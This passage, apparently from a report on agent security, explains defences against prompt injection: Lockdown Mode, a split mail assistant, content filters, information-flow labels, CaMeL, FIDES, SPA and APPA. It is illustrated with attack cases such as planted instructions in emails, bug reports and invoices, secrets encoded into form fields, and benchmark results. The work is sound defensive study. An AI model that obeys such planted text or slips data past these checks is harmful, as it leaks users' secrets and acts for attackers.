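| Freedom to act and communicate | A travel assistant asks before each booking and doesn't open addresses it has written itself | Bookings while the user is away |

Willison considers an agent's ability to send data out by far the easiest condition to restrict without making the agent much less useful. That is true of an assistant that answers questions about documents, but one that answers mail has to send mail. For a company's support mailbox, blocking untrusted input would be even worse than blocking outgoing mail, because nearly all the incoming mail comes from strangers.

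If an agent keeps all its capabilities, Meta accepts supervision by a person "or another reliable means of validation". Meta says a compliant design can still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning, and the 13.6% refusal rate suggests that this is common. It also hopes that other AI systems will eventually do the supervising. Whether auto mode already qualifies depends on what counts as reliable. A checker that stops 89% of dangerous commands is much better than an inattentive person, but it is less certain than removing the tool.

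### Restricted modes

Some vendors now let users block the routes through which an agent could leak data with a single setting. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it is for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams.

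In this mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. A website's owner therefore can't learn anything from which pages ChatGPT opens, as was possible in ZombieAgent. The mode also turns off Deep Research and the agent mode, and may prevent ChatGPT from displaying pictures. On personal accounts, it blocks actions in connected apps that conflict with its protections.

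In organisations, administrators decide which apps remain available. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* advises them to judge an action by who can see its effects. Reading from a trusted app is less risky than writing to it, and writing is especially risky if an outsider might see the result, as when an agent posts in a Slack channel with guests from other companies.

The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, and users can switch it off for a single chat. Even with it on, ChatGPT can follow a hostile instruction in an uploaded file and give a wrong answer, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it will prevent every data leak. Willison welcomed the mode because its restrictions don't rely on a model's judgement. He added that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

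### Splitting a mail assistant in two

A developer can sometimes keep all three properties by dividing them between sessions. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has partway through a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A mail assistant that sends replies needs a different division.

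Suppose a piano teacher wants an assistant to move lessons when parents write to ask. A single session would read mail from outsiders, see the teacher's calendar and send replies. The software can divide the work as follows:

1. A reading session receives one email at a time. It has no tool that can send or fetch anything. It fills in a form with the kind of request, chosen from a list of five, and a date and time.
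2. Ordinary code checks the form. The date and time must match a lesson slot in the next 60 days, and the code passes anything else to the teacher.
3. The code looks up the sender in the teacher's contacts and sets the recipient. If the sender isn't there, the teacher deals with the email.
4. A sending session receives the completed form and the contact's name. It checks the calendar and writes the reply without ever seeing the email.

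The email's text must not reach the sending session in any form, including the subject line, quotations, links and attachments. The reading session must not pass on a summary either, because a planted instruction can survive in it. For the same reason, the two sessions must not share a memory or a folder of notes, and the teacher must not paste the email into the sending session.

A hostile email can still make the reading session fill in the form wrongly, so the assistant might offer to move a lesson that nobody wanted moved. But the email can't make the sending session write a phishing message, because no field in the form can hold one.

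The reading session should see only one email, with no way to search the rest of the mailbox, so that it has no other secrets to encode. If it could search, an attacker might have it encode a secret in the form. With five kinds of request, 60 days and ten slots a day, the form has 3,000 possible combinations, enough to encode between 11 and 12 bits. A reply that mentioned the date and time could then pass some of this to the recipient.

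This design works for requests that fit the form. But if a parent asks whether a child with a sore wrist should keep practising, the sending session can't answer because it never receives the question. The reading session can draft a reply instead, and the teacher can check the text and the recipient before pressing "send". A teacher who gets a few such questions a day can manage that much checking.

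## Can a system track private data and block it at the exit?

The piano teacher's form works because a request to move a lesson fits into a few fixed fields. An agent that writes a report, however, has to combine private records with text from outside, and the system must then determine who may receive the result. It can search the finished text for secrets or track where the text came from.

### Searching outgoing text for secrets

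A content filter checks outgoing messages and web requests for patterns, such as the format of a card number or an access key. GitHub scans what agents post to public repositories this way. Such filters are easy to add and catch many accidental leaks, such as a password copied into a bug report.

A filter matches characters, but the same information can take many forms. Suppose a salary file lists Maria's pay as £61,400. A filter that searches for this figure would miss both "just over sixty-one thousand pounds" and "Maria earns more than her manager". Translating or encoding the text also defeats it. A looser pattern causes false alarms, because 61,400 might also be the number of visitors to a website.

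A filter that uses a language model can recognise some rewording, but *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes content filters as vulnerable to paraphrase and useful only as an extra layer. Some leaks leave no wording to recognise. Shim and colleagues had an agent tidy a list of true and false facts, and the entries it kept revealed which were true. A filter also has to take the recipient into account, because an email containing Maria's salary can go to Maria, but the same email can't go to her neighbour.

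### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control relies on the source of data rather than its wording. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, the software labels each item an agent reads, carries the labels over to anything the agent makes from it, and checks them before each tool call.

A secrecy label lists the people who may read an item, and a trust label records whether an outsider could have influenced the item. When the agent combines two items with reader lists R₁ and R₂, only people on both lists, R₁ ∩ R₂, may read the result. The result is trusted only if both items are.

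Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give two basic rules for using these labels:

- **Secrecy rule:** the agent may send data only if everyone who will receive it is on its reader list.
- **Trust rule:** the agent may take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision.

Suppose Ana works in personnel and asks an agent to compare her company's salaries with an industry survey on an outside website. Ana and her colleague Ben may read the salary file. Carl, a stranger, may not. The labels on the agent's context change as it works:

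| Step | Who may read the context | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | Anyone | Trusted |
| The agent fetches the survey | Anyone | Untrusted |
| The agent opens the salary file | Ana and Ben | Untrusted |

The secrecy rule also applies to the fetch, because a web address can carry data out. The software allows the fetch here because the context contains nothing secret yet. It would have blocked the fetch if the agent had opened the salary file first. The agent can open the file at any point, because opening it sends nothing outside the company.

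The agent now tries to email its comparison to Ben and to Carl, and the outcome depends on the rules in force. The last two columns show the outcome if Ana had typed in the industry figures herself, so that the agent never opened the website.

| Rules in force | To Ben, after the website | To Carl, after the website | To Ben, no website | To Carl, no website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy only | Sent | Blocked | Sent | Blocked |
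| Trust only | Blocked | Blocked | Sent | Sent |
| Both must hold | Blocked | Blocked | Sent | Blocked |
| Either is enough; otherwise ask Ana | Sent | Ana decides | Sent | Sent |

If text planted in the survey makes the agent write to Carl, the secrecy rule blocks the email no matter how thoroughly the text has misled the model. The secrecy rule doesn't protect Ben from a fraudulent message in Ana's name, because Ben is allowed to read everything in the context. The trust rule blocks that message, but it also blocks the honest comparison that Ana wanted Ben to have.

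The last row follows a sample policy that Microsoft wrote for Teams messages. It lets the email to Carl through when there is no website in the context, on the assumption that no outsider could have caused the email. Costa and colleagues likewise assume that a release in a trusted context is intentional. But in tests by the Singapore and Korean institutes, agents guessed wrong email addresses with no attacker present. A company worried about such mistakes needs the secrecy rule in every context.

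### Writing the plan before reading anything

In April 2025, Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that a new design from Google DeepMind broke with years of "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL builds on a pattern that Willison had proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and acts while another reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

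1. A planning model reads the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any outside text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only the requested value.
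4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of its sources and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a function written in ordinary code checks these records and allows or refuses the call.

In one sample program, the agent reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. Someone who can post in the channel could trick the quarantined model into returning a different address, but they could not add a step or change the text being sent, because the planning model had already set both.

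Even with the models separated, the meeting time could still go to the wrong person. To prevent this, the interpreter records the source of each value, including that the address came from the channel. A policy can then require recipients to come from a trusted source, such as the company directory. If the program were sending a private file, another policy could check that the new recipient was on the file's reader list. The trusted-source requirement would block the message even if the address in the channel were correct.

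Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. The attacks are hidden in material the agent reads. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a much larger drop in completed tasks for banking alone. CaMeL completed 37.5% of the banking tasks with its policies on, about half its rate with them off, when some attacks succeeded. Banking is hard for this design because the right actions often depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues found this dependence in 44% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks. A rival system in the same comparison completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and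 resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Some of CaMeL's loss therefore comes from its particular policies and software rather than from labelling itself.

The LLMbda paper also identifies a gap in CaMeL's tracking. When a program fails, CaMeL tries again using the error messages, but the new attempt starts with clean labels even though untrusted data may have shaped those messages. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists other weaknesses, including CaMeL's trust in the user's initial prompt. If an employee pasted in a stranger's prompt, as in Anthropic's exercise with the cloud login keys, CaMeL would plan the theft.

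### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model keep planning as it works. The software maintains a label for the whole context. When a tool returns a result with a stricter label, FIDES stores it under a name, such as "read_emails_0", and shows the model only the name. The context keeps its old label because the model has not seen the contents.

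The model can still pass on data that it can't see. When asked to forward three emails to a Slack user, it calls the sending tool with the variable name "read_emails_0" as the message, and FIDES replaces the name with the emails. Because the model never saw the emails, they couldn't have influenced its choice of recipient. If the user wants a summary, a quarantined model writes one and FIDES stores it under another variable name. A malicious email can still corrupt the summary, but it can't change who receives it.

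Some tasks require the planner to use information from the hidden text. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting that the emails propose, the planner's next step depends on whether they propose one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no and pass only that bit to the planner. A company may decide that it is acceptable for one untrusted bit to influence a calendar. If the planner reads the full text instead, the context becomes untrusted and the trust rule applies to everything that follows.

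Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, so the checks provided the security. Hiding the text made the checks less costly in three of the four settings, as the share of tasks completed without an attack shows:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
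|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Part of the loss was deliberate, because several banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule forbids. GPT-4o also confused the names of stored items. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

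The count of zero successful attacks needs some qualification. The researchers labelled as untrusted every kind of field in which AgentDojo plants an attack, so no attack could arrive in a field wrongly labelled as trusted. A company would have no list of such fields. The researchers also excluded a few attacks that the benchmark had scored as successful, including some in which the policy permitted the action. For example, the policy let an agent that had read untrusted text post a Slack message if the message contained no web address and revealed nothing secret. An outsider could use that permission to write to colleagues in the user's name.

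FIDES does not stop every leak through the agent's choices either. Someone who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may infer something about the private data. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive to prevent all such inferences, because once the agent had read anything secret, it could hardly use any tool whose effects an outsider can see.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a case similar to Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration. A public bug report contains instructions for the agent to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a reply. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so makes its context private, and the software then blocks it from posting a public comment.

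The developer has to label each source of data, and a tool with no labels counts as trusted and public. If someone connects a new mailbox and forgets to label it, the software will treat strangers' emails as safe to obey and private ones as safe to publish. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter. With a stricter default, a forgotten label would cause an unnecessary block, which people are more likely to notice than a leak.

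### Data that stays from one request to the next

Many agents now keep results for later use. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to save an invoice's details on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday. If the invoice were fraudulent, the agent would save the attacker's account number and then send the money there, even if it followed the user's request exactly and the invoice contained no planted instruction.

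SPA, published in August 2026, stores each result with its labels. In the invoice example, the planning model on Tuesday sees only a description, such as "details of the Acme invoice", and writes a complete plan. Before any tool runs, ordinary code follows the labels through every step of the plan, including conditional steps. It finds that an untrusted account number would reach the payment tool, so it rejects the whole plan, and it would do so even if the invoice were genuine.

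Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on a modified version that spreads each task over several requests.

| | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, no label checks | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Single requests, with label checks | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests, no label checks | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Several requests, with label checks | 0.2% | 35.3% |

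At least two of the successes in the last row were scoring errors, because SPA had rejected those plans. But planning before reading had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the label checks lowered the attack success rate by only a fraction of a percentage point, and they cut the number of completed tasks by almost half.

This comparison probably understates the value of the labels, because the benchmark's attacks rarely target stored data. When the researchers let later planners see the stored contents, which should have made delayed attacks easier, the success rate rose only to 0.6%. The results are therefore weak evidence of how SPA would perform against an attack like ZombieAgent, which used ChatGPT's memory.

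CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, also checks the plan before any tool runs, but if the plan fails, it returns the errors to the planning model and allows another try. SPA allows only one attempt, because a model that keeps revising an unsafe plan may eventually find a version that passes the check. If the check is sound, any plan that passes should be safe, and a second attempt could allow many legitimate tasks to go ahead. The single attempt therefore mainly guards against mistakes in the policies, which people write by hand.

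### Why everything ends up secret

A combined label can only stay the same or become stricter. Once Ana's agent has opened the salary file, anything it writes in that session carries the label "Ana and Ben", even a lunch invitation meant for the whole company. This gradual spread of restrictions is called label creep. In Microsoft's example, an inbox contains one email from Priya and another from Marco. After reading both, the agent can write only to its own user, because neither sender may read the other's email.

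Software could limit the spread of labels by working out which parts of the context influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe research that identifies the influential messages and has the model answer again with only those in view. The new answer then needs only the labels of those messages.

Another approach is to divide the work among several agents, so that only some of them handle secret data. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tested this by simulating more than 9,000 random tasks, each with 4 to 20 tool calls distributed among 5 to 20 agents. Some calls brought in secret data, and any agent that received or passed on such data kept the secret label from then on. The paper measured the share of tool calls that either introduced secret data or took place under a secret label.

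Labels spread least when agents could contact each other directly. With five agents and four secret calls, routing everything through a central coordinator put about 5 percentage points more of the calls under a secret label than an ideal arrangement would. A ring, in which each agent talks only to its neighbours, added about 3 points. Even the ideal arrangement left many calls under a secret label. Giving all the secret calls to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread, as did using more agents. But the number of direct links grows from 10 among five agents to 190 among 20, and someone has to monitor them all.

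The simulation included no language model and no real work, so its percentages don't predict how many tasks a company would lose. A secret label also doesn't always block a call, since Ana's agent could still write to Ben under the secrecy rule. Gregory and colleagues assumed that no one ever removes a label. Their conclusion that design alone can't prevent the loss is convincing for systems where labels are permanent, but they don't show how much of the loss a few well-chosen exceptions would recover.

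### What an agent can do after a block

Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA to help an agent continue after a failed check. They prove that reading more data can never clear a block caused by secrecy or trust, because it can only make the labels stricter. When APPA blocks a call, it therefore gives the agent a list of permitted ways to continue, such as completing a required step first, getting permission for that one call, or passing the data through an approved tool that removes names.

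APPA can also have the agent read private data in a temporary branch, a copy of the session that the software later discards. Suppose a user asks an agent to check that an employee's record is on file and then send a routine update to all staff. If the agent opens the record in its main session, the label will block the update. If it opens the record in a branch that can return only "yes" or "no", it can still send the update, provided the company has decided that this answer may leave the branch. The branch limits what can come back but can't guarantee that the answer is true.

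The researchers tested APPA on AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks, with five runs of each task per model. They avoided AgentDojo because newer models resist its attacks without help. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, withstood all 160 attempts in the simulated office with no defence at all. On AgentThreatBench, the same model was vulnerable:

| Model | Unprotected: tasks completed, of 120 | Unprotected: attacks that succeeded | With APPA: tasks completed, of 120 | With APPA: attacks that succeeded |
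|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 17 | 83 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 105 | 16 | 77 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 110 | 14 | 91 | 0 |

No attack succeeded against the protected models, even when the researchers added instructions encouraging them to obey text in documents. With those instructions, 60 of 120 attacks succeeded against unprotected Luna.

APPA probably reduces task completion somewhat less than the table suggests. About half of Luna's 37 failures under APPA came from four tasks with scoring problems. In three of them, a correct answer lacked the exact phrase that the scoring program required. In the fourth, the instructions were to look up a customer, but the agent got credit only if it also closed the customer's ticket.

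On a second benchmark, Bench-Corp, Luna completed 88% of the office tasks with all the ways forward available, 56.5% without branches, and 35% without the list of remedies. No attack succeeded in any of these versions, so simply refusing would have been just as secure but far less useful. However, Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's features, so the 88% figure is favourable to APPA.

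Across both benchmarks, APPA allowed no successful attacks in 1,320 runs. These runs repeat only 44 tasks, and one team wrote the policies for all of them. The result is good evidence that APPA enforces its policies under attack, but it will not protect a company well if the company's policy is carelessly written.

### Who may release a secret

Declassification is a decision to release restricted data to someone who could not otherwise receive it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes it from endorsement, which lets untrusted data influence a protected decision. Ana's company declassifies salary data if it gives Carl the average for a pay survey. It endorses the survey page if it uses the page's figures to set next year's pay.

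The right to read data doesn't include the right to release it. Ben may open the salary file, but the company decides whether Carl may see anything from it. The company can give that decision to a named manager or set a rule in advance, such as allowing the release of averages. Such rules need care, because if the company publishes the average of ten salaries and then the average of the remaining nine after someone leaves, anyone can work out that person's pay from the two averages.

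A model should not make this decision alone, because it may be relying on text from the person who wants the secret. That person can write on a web page that the salaries are already public, or that the manager has agreed. Restricting the model to a short answer doesn't solve this. Zhou and Zhang consider a system that gets only a yes or no from a source on whether a draft is approved for external release. A wrong "yes" still releases the whole document. FIDES's yes-or-no question about a meeting is safer because a wrong answer only adds a calendar entry.

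A model can still help by checking a report for salaries, much as FlowSeal's separate model checks for protected records. It can also prepare a version without the salaries and explain to the manager who would receive what. APPA even allows a model to approve releases within limits the company sets beforehand. If the company allows only its own auditors as recipients, a misled model can't approve an email to Carl.

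When a person approves a release, the software should apply the decision as narrowly as possible, especially since people approve most of the prompts they see. In APPA, an approval covers a single call with a specific recipient and content, and leaves the labels unchanged. A manager who lets the agent send Carl the average has not approved a second email to Carl, or the same email to someone else.

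Every program that handles the message has to enforce this limit. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who approves sending one summary to Alice. The system records the approval correctly but gives the agent a general permission to send mail. The mail service finds this permission valid and would also deliver the summary to Bob.
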